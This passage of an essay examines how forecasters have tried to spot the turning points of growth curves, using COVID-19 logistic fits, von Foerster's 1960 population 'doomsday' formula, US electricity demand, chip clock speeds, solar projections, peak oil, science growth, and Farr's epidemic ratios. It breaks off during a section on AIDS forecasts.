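In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Tátrai and Várallyay (2020) made an earlier attempt to identify in advance which forecasts deserved trust. They studied Chinese provinces where the outbreak was already over. They refitted an S-curve to the first ten days of data, then eleven, and so on, and compared each estimated total with the real one. With about ten days of data, the estimates were usually 10 to 50 times too high, and they fell over the next 10 to 20 days. From this, the researchers derived the rule that a forecast becomes reliable once the estimated total is less than three times the current count.

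They then applied it to data up to 27 March 2020:

| Country | Estimated total | Estimated total divided by current count | Reliable by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5,288 | 1.55 | yes |
| United States | 272,177 | 2.68 | yes |
| India | 16,493 | 18.59 | no |
| United Kingdom | 282,643 | 19.43 | no |

According to the fits, Brazil would have 95% of its total cases by 6 April and the United States by 10 April. For ratios between 2 and 3, the rule implied that the true total would be lower than the estimate. By 20 July, WHO had counted 7.6 million cases in the Americas. Wang and colleagues, whose global forecast was also too low, expected Brazil to end with 1.7 million cases, more than 300 times the supposedly reliable estimate.

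The rule is partly circular, because the ratio depends on the estimated total. A fit that puts the total far too low also produces a low ratio, and so looks reliable under the rule. The Chinese data were also a poor guide, because strict measures had ended those outbreaks abruptly and the early fits were therefore too high. Sandberg and colleagues would treat the estimate as an upper bound in such a case. Tátrai and Várallyay left out places where the curve did not fit, including Hubei, the province with most of China's cases. They did state clearly that their forecasts assumed no change in testing or social behaviour, and both changed a great deal that spring.

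Some logistic forecasts did better. Deif and El-Naggar (2021), in *Modeling the COVID-19 spread, a case study of Egypt*, report that their model correctly predicted the timing of Egypt's first peak and the size of the wave, and that it predicted the size long before the authorities announced it. A second wave arrived while the article was under review, so they had to extend the study. This suggests that a logistic curve can describe one wave well, but its predicted total doesn't include later waves of the epidemic.

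Fits for other diseases also seem to stabilize at about the turning point or soon after. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size converged once the data extended slightly past the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied a more flexible S-curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, where the second wave began to slow on 24 May. The estimated total was 223 cases (range 200 to 247) with data up to 25 May, 271 with data up to 29 May, and 249, give or take two, with data up to 6 June. The study concluded that the turning point was detectable on 31 May, a week after it happened.

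A week's delay is short compared with the years economists needed to recognise a change in productivity growth. But recognising the turn a week late doesn't help somebody who wanted to know on 10 May when it would come.

### Spain in March 2020

A model can also fit past data well and still allow two opposite futures. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) shows this for Spain. The country closed its schools on 11 March 2020, imposed a strict lockdown on 14 March and shut all non-essential businesses on 30 March. The turning point in the paper is the peak in active cases (people currently registered as ill), so it comes later than the peak in new cases.

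In their model, people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they do essential work or because they break the rules. An infected person passes on the virus at a rate β when everyone is free to move, and recovers or dies at a rate ρ. As long as only a small part of the population has caught the virus, active cases at first grow at the rate β − ρ. After a long confinement, the rate approaches

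β·p/(p + q) − ρ

If this is negative, the lockdown eventually stops the epidemic. If it is positive, the lockdown only slows the epidemic, and growth settles into a new exponential. In both cases the curve bends downwards for weeks, so the bend does not show which is happening.

The middle values that Castro and colleagues estimated for Spain were β = 0.425, ρ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day. The table compares them with a lockdown that differs only in that people leave it less often:

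| | p = 0.007 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before confinement | 1.7 days | 1.7 days |
| Doubling time on 29 March | 5.2 days | 5.8 days |
| Active cases on 29 March | 9% more | – |
| Active cases 100 days after 11 March | about 13 times as many | – |
| Long-run behaviour | doubling every 31 days | peak after 54 days, then halving every 49 days |

On 29 March, after 18 days of confinement, the two epidemics differ by 9% in size and by about half a day in doubling time, which ordinary reporting errors could hide. One will peak in early May, while the other will keep growing until it starts to run out of people to infect.

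Castro and colleagues fitted the model to the data up to 29 March and allowed for every combination of parameter values compatible with those data. They found a 26% chance that the lockdown would stop the epidemic and a 74% chance that it would only slow it. Active cases peaked around 18 April. This one success does not refute the forecast, because an outcome with a 26% chance should sometimes happen. The data also ended before measures were tightened on 30 March.

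They also argue that better data would not remove the problem. When they fitted the model to artificial data without any noise, they again got a wide range of possible paths. The lockdown did not stop the epidemic in those data, and the fit gave only a 3% chance that it would. Perfect data therefore almost settled whether the epidemic would stop, but not how large it would become. Even after the real epidemic's peak, with data up to 9 May, the date when active cases would drop below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

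A logistic or Gompertz curve could not have produced the 74%. Every such curve has a ceiling, so an observer who fits one assumes that the epidemic will stop and can learn from the data only when. *An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model* made a logistic forecast for Spain on 4 April of about 154,000 total cases, with a 95% range of 149,000 to 158,000. The curve explained 99.96% of the variation in the data. The narrow range reflects only uncertainty about the logistic curve's parameters, not the possibility that the epidemic follows some other curve, such as the long plateau with new cases every day that Castro and colleagues observed in Spain that July.

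### When people change the curve

These failures had two causes. The early data may contain too little information about the ceiling even though the process stays the same, as in Cook's simulation. Or the process may change after the forecast, so that even perfect knowledge of the old curve gives the wrong answer. More readings help with the first problem but can't help with the second until the change has happened.

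Santamaría and Hortal (2020), in *Chasing the ghost of infection past*, found many such changes in Spain within a month. They divided the curves of cases and deaths into stretches with different growth rates, then estimated when the infections behind each change occurred. The growth rate fell four times, by 19% to 71%, and they dated these falls to infections before 3 March and on 5–8, 10–12 and 14–18 March. Three of the four falls therefore began before the strict lockdown.

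The phase formula would give the wrong phase for all of them. If people stay at home and the growth rate halves, 1 − g/k equals 50%, as if the epidemic were halfway to its ceiling. As Castro and colleagues point out, only a small part of the population in most countries seemed to have caught the virus even by July. Growth had slowed because people met each other less, and it could speed up again when they went out more. Case numbers alone don't show whether growth slowed for this reason or because the virus was running out of people to infect.

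Santamaría and Hortal found no identifiable effect of the tighter measures of 30 March, whereas Castro and colleagues thought the measures might have played an important part in stopping the epidemic. If the tightening did nothing, Spain was already on one of the paths in the 26%. Failing to find an effect is only weak evidence that there was none, since a moderate change in growth is hard to detect in a few weeks of noisy data.

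Fitting one curve to the whole history, including the data after the forecast, can help separate the two causes, though only in hindsight. If the curve fits well with the same parameters throughout, the process probably did not change and the early data could not determine the ceiling. If every reasonable curve needs new parameters partway through, the process changed. By this test, the limits of the early data are enough to explain Cook's failed fits, but in Spain in March 2020 the process clearly changed as well.

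A forecast can change what people do. Sandberg and colleagues note that if a gloomy forecast persuades a government to act, and the epidemic then turns out smaller than predicted, the forecast has succeeded. Comparing it with the outcome would make it look like a mistake.

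## When the turn came sooner than the trend implied

Covid-19 forecasters could compare their curves with the outcome within weeks, but a famous forecast of world population took more than thirty years to fail. For much of that time, it was more accurate than demographers' projections.

### World population and 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population in the journal Science. They had collected 24 estimates, which ran from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

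N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The estimates typically lay about 7% above or below the curve, which reaches infinity in November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

The three had a theory to go with the fit. The usual argument for a logistic curve is that crowded individuals compete. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and so act as one large coalition against nature. A bigger coalition finds better ways to survive, so its growth rate rises with its size. With the exponent they found, twice as many people means about twice the growth rate. On their curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left. (They also wrote that each doubling takes 0.445 of the time left, but their own equation gives about one half.)

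They also claimed that the method had a good record, since Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his day to predict the 2026 date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these errors are measured from 2026, which was itself an extrapolation, so they show that earlier fits would have roughly agreed with the later one, not that any of them was right.

The exact day was probably a joke. It is a Friday the 13th and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe people would multiply to infinity and used the equation to draw attention to birth control. The paper gives no such reason for the date, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes.

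A more serious defence was that the paper's subtitle made the date conditional. It said population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia." Another reply to critics, in 1962, put the difference between "projections" and "forecasts" in its title. Demographers use the first word for the consequences of an assumption and the second for a claim about what will happen. The original paper was less careful. It concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, which is a forecast.

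The table compares the formula with the United Nations' current estimates, in billions of people at mid-year. The last two columns give the average annual growth rate over the following five years, in percent.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | UN compared with formula | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | +7% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965 | 3.04 | 3.34 | +10% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
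| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | +12% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | +12% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | +11% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1985 | 4.49 | 4.87 | +8% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | +4% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1995 | 5.91 | 5.76 | −3% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | −12% | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The real growth rate peaked in 1963 but stayed above the curve's until about 1975, so the population's lead over the curve kept growing until then. The lead then shrank and disappeared in late 1993 or early 1994. This fits both IBTimes UK's statement that population fell behind around 1993 and the remark in Willms' *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead of schedule halfway to the 2026 date.

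After that, the formula failed quickly. It gives a world population of 76 billion for mid-2024, when the actual figure was 8.2 billion. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference" on the predicted doomsday.

### When the series gave the break away

Someone who checked only the population level would have trusted the curve for thirty years. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two follow-ups from that period, both published in *Science*: his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987) and James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975). Population was about 7% ahead of the formula in 1987, but it had been 12% ahead in 1975.

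The two growth rates crossed in about 1975, but comparing them would not have exposed the break immediately, because population totals contain errors. If each total is uncertain by 1%, independently of the others, the change in the lead between two dates is uncertain by 1.4% and must reach 2.8% to equal two standard errors. Measured from 1975, it does so in about 1984, ten years before the level fell below the curve.

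A simpler check is to work out doomsday afresh from the current growth rate. On a true hyperbola, the answer is always the same date. With the average growth of each decade, the results are:

- 2014, from growth in the 1960s
- 2029, from growth in the 1970s
- 2040, from growth in the 1980s
- 2063, from growth in the 1990s

By 1980, doomsday had moved back by about 15 years in a decade. An observer who accepts a changing date can keep refitting the curve forever. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a hyperbola with an exponent of 1.17 that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

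Nobody could have recognised the 1963 peak in growth at the time. Growth averaged about 2% in both halves of the 1960s, and part of the peak was a rebound from the famine in China, which had reduced births and increased deaths a few years earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and that nobody knew it then.

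### What the critics knew in 1961

The first letters and the authors' reply, published as *Doomsday* by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), filled eleven pages of *Science*. Ansley Coale, a Princeton demographer, wrote in later that year. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the critics objected that the model neglected practical limits on how quickly people can multiply.

In 1960, there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, which would limit population growth to 3.5% a year even if nobody died. The curve's growth rate exceeds that from about 1998. With a more realistic 8 deaths per 1,000, the limit is 2.7%, which the curve exceeds from about 1990. A demographer could therefore have shown in 1960 that the formula would fail well before 2026 unless birth rates rose.

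The cause of the population growth gave a stronger reason to doubt that it would continue. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the research institute IIASA near Vienna, told Tiroler Tageszeitung that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once most children survive, child mortality can't fall much further, so this source of acceleration runs out. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that experts knew this in 1960 and that there was never any reason to expect such growth to continue.

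Spears and Cohen can both be right, because an expert could know that the acceleration had to end without knowing that the growth rate was about to peak. This knowledge did not produce better numbers at first. Even the highest of the UN's 1951 projections put the 1980 population at about 3.6 billion. The hyperbola gave 4.0 billion, and the real figure was 4.4 or 4.5 billion. Nathan Keyfitz, a demographer who compared about a thousand population forecasts with later counts, found "ample room for improvement". *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (Keyfitz 1982) considers whether knowing the causes helps at all. In this case, it helped predict the eventual direction but not the next twenty years.

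The economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the forecast in Science in 2026. He credits it with beating the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his example of an observer in 200 BCE who, by extrapolating growth since the Neolithic, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. So the acceleration had stopped before, and a fit that starts at the time of Christ omits most of that earlier episode.

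Birchenall faults von Foerster and his colleagues for treating a temporary demographic change as a universal law, not for their mathematics. To make the same point about today's fears of depopulation, he jokingly applied Japan's natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole world and predicted that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (A constant decrease of 0.77% would leave about two million people alive on that date, so his prediction needs some further assumption.) Ediev, who is more sympathetic to the theory, thinks the good fit may reflect a real feedback in which more people produced more knowledge and more knowledge kept more people alive. If so, von Foerster and his colleagues were right about one cause of growth but did not foresee that people would choose to have fewer children.

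### American electricity after 1973

Population moved away from its curve over decades, whereas American electricity demand left its trend within one year. The industry took about eight years to accept the change.

Americans bought 0.29 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1950, 0.69 trillion in 1960 and 1.39 trillion in 1970. Sales doubled about every ten years, growing roughly 7% a year. From 1961 to 1973, the yearly increase stayed between about 5% and 9%. Power companies planned for this growth to continue. A large coal or nuclear plant could take ten years from order to operation, so companies ordering plants in 1973 had to predict demand as far ahead as 1983.

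Sales in 1973 were 1.71 trillion kilowatt-hours. Another doubling would have brought them to 3.4 trillion in 1983. The actual figure was about 2.15 trillion, because growth had fallen to an average of 2.3% a year.

The industry's reliability council, NERC, published the companies' combined ten-year forecasts every year from 1974. The first forecast was for peak demand to grow by about 7.5% a year, but the forecast growth rate fell to roughly 5% by 1978 and 3% by 1982. Each forecast started from the latest actual figure and climbed too steeply, so the lines fan out when plotted on a single chart. Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck analysed the forecasts in their 1985 paper "The NERC Fan".

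The errors were large even though the forecasters kept learning. Peak demand in 1974 was about 350 gigawatts. Growth of 7.5% a year would have raised it to about 670 by 1983, but the actual peak that year was about 450. The difference is more than the capacity of 200 large reactors.

Sales did not grow at all in 1974, after thirteen years in which the smallest increase had been about 5%. The break was obvious without a statistical test, but an oil embargo had begun in October 1973 and a recession followed, so a forecaster could reasonably blame both and expect growth to recover. It seemed to in 1976, when sales rose about 6%. Then the yearly increase shrank four years in a row, to about 1% in 1980. It took perhaps five more years of data after 1974 to show that the break was lasting.

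Electricity prices were an earlier sign. The real price of electricity had fallen for decades because each generation of power plants was larger and more efficient. The historian Richard Hirsh has shown that these improvements stalled in the 1960s. By the early 1970s, prices had begun to rise. In November 1972, almost a year before the embargo, Duane Chapman, Timothy Tyrrell and Timothy Mount argued in Science that rising prices would make demand grow much more slowly than the industry expected.

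Suppose, as a simplified example, that rising incomes add 4% a year to demand, and that a price increase of 1% eventually reduces demand by 1%. Demand then grows by 7% a year if prices fall by 3% a year, but by only 2% if prices rise by 2%. A chart of past sales shows the 7% but not how much of it came from falling prices. Chapman and his colleagues did not foresee the embargo, but their argument depended only on prices no longer falling.

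The mistake was expensive because the companies had already ordered the plants. They cancelled about a hundred reactors between 1972 and 1982, some after years of construction. In the Pacific Northwest, a public consortium called the Washington Public Power Supply System had begun five reactors to meet the expected growth. It finished one and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. By that year, American utilities had about a third more capacity than the summer peak required, compared with a customary reserve of about a fifth.

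### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it can take per second. It rose quickly for decades, and the readings are almost free of noise because manufacturers print them on the box. These are the fastest desktop processors that Intel had on sale:

| Date | Clock speed (megahertz) | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | 66 | – |
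| March 2000 | 1,000 | 21 months |
| November 2002 | 3,060 | 20 months |
| November 2004 | 3,800 | 77 months |

The semiconductor industry publishes joint roadmaps so that its suppliers can prepare. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors projected clock speeds of 6.7 gigahertz in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and almost 29 in 2016. This forecast was cautious by the standards of the time, with clock speeds doubling every 44 months, about twice as long as they had recently been taking.

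Even so, the forecast was far too high. Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October 2004. Its desktop processors did not reach 6 gigahertz until 2023, and then only in short bursts on their best cores. The 2007 roadmap reduced the expected increase in clock speed to about 8% a year, which also proved optimistic.

Heat was the obstacle. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

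C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension, and the voltage with it, to 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance falls to 0.7 and the square of the voltage to 0.49, while the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half as much power. Since twice as many fit on the same area, the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

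The scheme works only as long as the voltage keeps falling. At low voltages, transistors no longer switch off completely, and the current that leaks through them rises exponentially as designers lower the switching threshold further. By the early 2000s, voltages had fallen from 5 volts to just over 1 and could hardly go lower. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks as before, power per transistor no longer falls, and heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation. The power of Intel's fastest chips rose from about 15 watts in 1993 to more than 100 in 2004, close to the most heat a fan can remove from an ordinary desktop computer.

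The doubling time for clock speeds had, if anything, become slightly shorter up to November 2002, so the bend test from the third section would have given no warning. The curve resembles the S-curve with no early damping that Sandberg and colleagues describe. A year later, the trend implied more than 4.5 gigahertz, but Intel was selling 3.2. The shortfall was clear, but it could have been a delay before the next generation of chips. Intel released those chips in February 2004, and they ran hotter and were hardly faster.

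The trend in power density had given an earlier warning. In February 2001, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel told a conference of chip designers that if the power density of processors kept rising at its current pace, it would reach that of a nuclear reactor by 2005 and that of the sun's surface by 2015. He was extrapolating an exponential, as in the roadmap, but obviously did not expect anyone to build such a chip. Power density could not keep rising at that pace, so at least one of its causes had to change, and clock speed was one of the main causes.

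This did not show when the change would come or what form it would take. The roadmap, too, was written with knowledge of the heat problem, and the industry had overcome a similar one before. Around 1990, mainframe transistors had become too hot to develop much further, so manufacturers switched to a cooler type that had until then been slower. An engineer in 2001 could reasonably hope for another replacement, but none arrived in time.

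Transistor counts kept rising regardless. The first Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, and Nvidia's H100, a much larger chip of a different kind, had 80 billion in 2022, a doubling about every two years. Designers used the extra transistors to add parallel processor cores. Programs that could divide their work among many cores continued to benefit, but those that could use only one no longer doubled in speed every couple of years.

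## When forecasters announced the turn too early

After 1973, American power companies kept forecasting steep growth, although demand was growing only about a third as fast as before. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake with solar power. For about two decades, it projected in its annual reports that new installations would level off, but they kept multiplying.

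### Solar power

The IEA publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's blog, describes his colleague Auke Hoekstra's well-known chart of the solar projections in these outlooks. Each edition's main scenario starts at the latest actual figure for annual installations and stays nearly flat, and the next edition's starts higher and is again nearly flat.

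Three of the projections, in gigawatts (GW) of capacity:

| Projection | What it showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | 180 GW reached in January 2015, about 2,200 GW by the end of 2024 |
| IEA, early 2016 | 50 GW added a year, with growth levelling out in 2017 | about 75 GW added in 2016 and 100 GW in 2017 |
| IEA, 2018 | additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | about 600 GW added in 2024 |

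The Energy Watch Group, a critic of the agency, pointed out the first failure, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Pulse Ghana reported the second projection, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported the third. Even in the most cautious 2018 scenario, solar capacity overtook every other source except gas by 2040. In 2022, the agency expected solar to pass gas in 2026 and coal in 2027.

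Simple extrapolation would have done no better in 2010. Annual additions had grown from about 1.4 GW in 2005 to 17 GW in 2010, doubling every 17 months. At that pace, total capacity would have reached about 47,000 GW by the end of 2024, some twenty times the actual figure, whereas the IEA's forecast was a twelfth of it. The doubling time instead lengthened to about 2.7 years, with additions growing roughly sixfold between 2010 and 2017 and sixfold again by 2024. The IEA was therefore right that the growth rate would fall, but it expected a far more abrupt slowdown.

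The IEA's standard defence is that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario shows what would follow if governments carried out the policies they had already adopted or announced. Governments did strengthen their support for solar, and the IEA can't be blamed for errors caused by policies the scenario explicitly excludes. But if governments keep adding policies, a scenario without new ones will underestimate solar every time, and readers who need a forecast have to correct for that.

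The defence also doesn't cover the agency's separate five-year renewables report, which the IEA does call a forecast. The IEA raised that forecast by 76% within two years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. Commercial analysts made similar errors. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF predicted the world would add 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and later raised this to 160 to 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie expected additions to peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, a level the industry had passed by 2021. Assumptions about policy are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

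The IEA has since raised its flat forecast again. In its 2025 outlook, it projects that the world will add an average of 540 to 650 GW of solar a year until 2035, depending on the scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That is close to what the world added in 2024.

This time there is more evidence for a slowdown. Solar additions nearly doubled in 2023, then rose by about a third in 2024 and roughly a tenth in 2025. BloombergNEF expected global additions to fall in 2026, and China's solar industry association expected a fall in China. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* still forecasts that renewable capacity will more than double by 2030, but lists problems with supply chains, grids and financing.

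China installs more than half of the world's panels, so its policy changes can distort the series. It ended guaranteed prices for new projects from June 2025, and developers rushed to finish before then. They connected about 93 GW in May and only 14 GW in June. A fall after such a rush is weak evidence of a lasting decline, because developers had finished some projects early that they would otherwise have built later. Annual additions also barely grew in 2018, after China cut its subsidies, but six years later they were almost six times as high. A lasting fall in annual additions would mean that total capacity had passed its turning point, but one weak year isn't enough to establish that.

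### Peak oil

In 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970. He reasoned that the total extracted must follow an S-curve because the amount of oil in the ground is finite. Annual production is the slope of that curve, so it peaks at the turning point.

Hubbert based the ceiling on two estimates of how much oil the United States would ever produce, 150 and 200 billion barrels, rather than on a fitted curve. He then drew a production curve for each estimate, with the area under the curve equal to that total. The first curve peaked in about 1965 and the second in about 1970. The extra 50 billion barrels, roughly as much as the country had pumped until then, delayed the peak by only about five years. As with the pond in the second section, the date of a turning point is often less sensitive to the ceiling than one might expect.

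US oil production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about half that. The forecast looked correct for 38 years. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The country has now produced well over 200 billion barrels, Hubbert's higher estimate of the total it would ever produce. That estimate was sensible for the oil that companies could extract profitably with the methods of his time, but new methods and higher prices increased that amount.

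Hubbert's forecast for the world failed sooner. Sandberg and colleagues report that he expected global oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000. Production instead rose from about 75 million barrels a day in 2000 to about 97 million in 2024. Their plot of later forecasts, arranged by the year each was made, shows that forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak. Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, even named a day, Thanksgiving 2005, though not entirely seriously.

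These forecasters had a lot of data and a sound reason to expect a peak eventually. The tendency of fits to put the turning point near the present probably affected some of their curves, but Sandberg and colleagues note that not every forecast came from an S-curve.

Some of the forecasts look better if you count only conventional oil. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in 1998 that its production would start to decline before 2010, and the IEA later dated the peak of conventional crude to 2008. The prediction would still have misled anyone who wanted to know when oil would become scarce, because cars run equally well on petrol made from shale oil. As with internet traffic and capacity, whether growth had turned depended on which quantity people measured.

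### The saturation of science

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that science was about to outgrow the society that paid for it. The numbers of scientists and publications had doubled every 10 to 15 years for three centuries, growing by about five orders of magnitude. Growth by two more orders of magnitude would give "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Today in Science History). Price concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. At the old pace, a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years.

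Growth had to slow eventually, but Price thought the slowdown had already begun. A June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books lists the signs he saw, including competition for trained scientists, a literature too large to manage and the size of government research budgets. Research took about 2% of both the labour force and national income. Price also estimated that the number of good scientists grows only with the square root of the total number of scientists, while costs grow with the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore take nine times as many scientists and 81 times the money, more than the whole national income.

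Price allowed that growth might not level off smoothly. It might instead swing up and down, or changed conditions might start a new S-curve on top of the old one. But in their foreword to the expanded edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield write that the book emphasised logistic growth and an "inevitable saturation".

Price was more specific two years later in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965). He reported that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further below the old trend since about 1950. He argued that the transition from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling. This put what he called "virtual breakdown" 30 to 45 years after 1950, between 1980 and 1995.

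On a logistic curve, the rule is about right if the transition starts when the growth rate has fallen 10% below its early value and ends at the turning point, 3.2 early doubling times later. But Price needed to know that the curve was logistic and that the shortfall since 1950 was the start of saturation. That was hard to judge in the years just after a world war, and he noted himself that the recovery had masked the first signs.

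Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, later measured what happened. They combined four databases of publications, the longest of which goes back to the seventeenth century, and counted all publications up to each year until 2018. Their best model divides the history into stretches of exponential growth:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
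| to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

World science therefore grew faster after 1952 than in the previous seventy years. Its growth was starting to accelerate in the period when Price thought its end had begun.

Bornmann and colleagues also fitted a single logistic curve and a single exponential to the whole period. They compared the two using a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. For all publications, the exponential scored 2,019 and the logistic curve 2,206. For the physical and technical sciences alone, the logistic curve was slightly ahead, at 3,331 against 3,346. Neither curve deserves much confidence, because models with several breaks scored far better, below 100 for the physical and technical sciences and below zero for all publications.

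The totals are cumulative, which can hide a recent slowdown. At 5.08% growth, the cumulative total equals about 20 years of current output. If annual output had stopped growing in 1980, the total would have been growing by only 1.7% a year in 2018, and the slowdown would very likely have shown up in the model. If output had stopped growing in 2013, the total would still have grown by 4% in 2018. The data therefore rule out a worldwide breakdown on Price's schedule, but not one that began shortly before the data end.

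Other measurements show the same direction but different rates. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted works that later papers cited and found three phases, with the growth rate tripling from each phase to the next and reaching 8 to 9% a year in the last. That figure is probably too high, because the count omits older works that nobody cites any more. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim also found that publications were still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction, according to an excerpt on Digital Scholarship.

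In 1965, Price expected developing countries to keep world science growing at its usual pace while the leading countries stalled, so the world figures alone do not show that he was wrong. Britain offers a partial test. Growth in its stock of publications slowed from 8.65% a year between 1959 and 1983 to 6.42% a year afterwards, which is far from a breakdown.

In *The Big Crunch*, the physicist David Goodstein (1994) argued that the exponential expansion of science had ended around 1970 and that scientists had been trying to ignore it ever since. His evidence included the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States, which had risen for a century and then stopped growing. This mattered more to a young American physicist looking for a university post than the worldwide number of papers did. Price's forecast was roughly right for some of the people and money in science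 but wrong for its publications.

### Farr's method

Epidemiologists have an older way to forecast a turn, which uses only the ratios between successive counts. William Farr, who compiled statistics at the General Register Office in London, applied it to smallpox deaths in 1840. While counts are rising, the ratio of each count to the one before is above 1. If that ratio shrinks by the same factor every period, it eventually falls below 1 and the counts start to decline. The counts then follow a symmetrical bell curve over the whole epidemic.

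In early 1866, a cattle plague was spreading through Britain. The politician Robert Lowe warned Parliament that the disease would keep multiplying as it had so far. Farr noticed that the ratios were falling, and forecast in a letter to a newspaper that the plague would soon subside. The table shows the figures:

| Four weeks ending | Farr's figures | Ratio to the previous figure | Actual new cases |
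|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 1865 | 9,597 | – | 9,597 |
| 2 December | 18,817 | 1.96 | 18,817 |
| 30 December | 33,835 | 1.80 | 33,835 |
| 27 January 1866 | 47,191 | 1.39 | 47,191 |
| 24 February | 43,182 (forecast) | 0.92 | about 57,000 |
| 24 March | 21,927 (forecast) | 0.51 | about 28,000 |
| 21 April | 5,226 (forecast) | 0.24 | about 16,000 |

Farr used a more elaborate version of the rule here. The second ratio is 0.92 times the first and the third is 0.78 times the second, so the ratios were falling faster. The factor 0.78 is itself 0.85 times 0.92, and Farr assumed that each later factor would also be 0.85 times the one before it. The next factor is then 0.66, which brings the ratio down to 0.92 and the count to 43,182.

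Farr's forecast was broadly right. Cases peaked about four weeks later than he expected and then fell more slowly than he had predicted. He did much better than Lowe. But fitting his formula took all four of his counts, so he had none left to test it. Parliament also required the slaughter of infected cattle that February, which surely helped to end the plague. We can't tell how much of the decline Farr's ratios had captured and how much came from the new law.

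### AIDS in the United States

Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California applied Farr's method to AIDS in 1990. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) gives their figures. New cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. Bregman and Langmuir projected 21,978 for 1988, 21,604 for 1989 and 18,363 for 1990. They expected new cases to fall to 921 in 1995, when the total would reach about 200,000.

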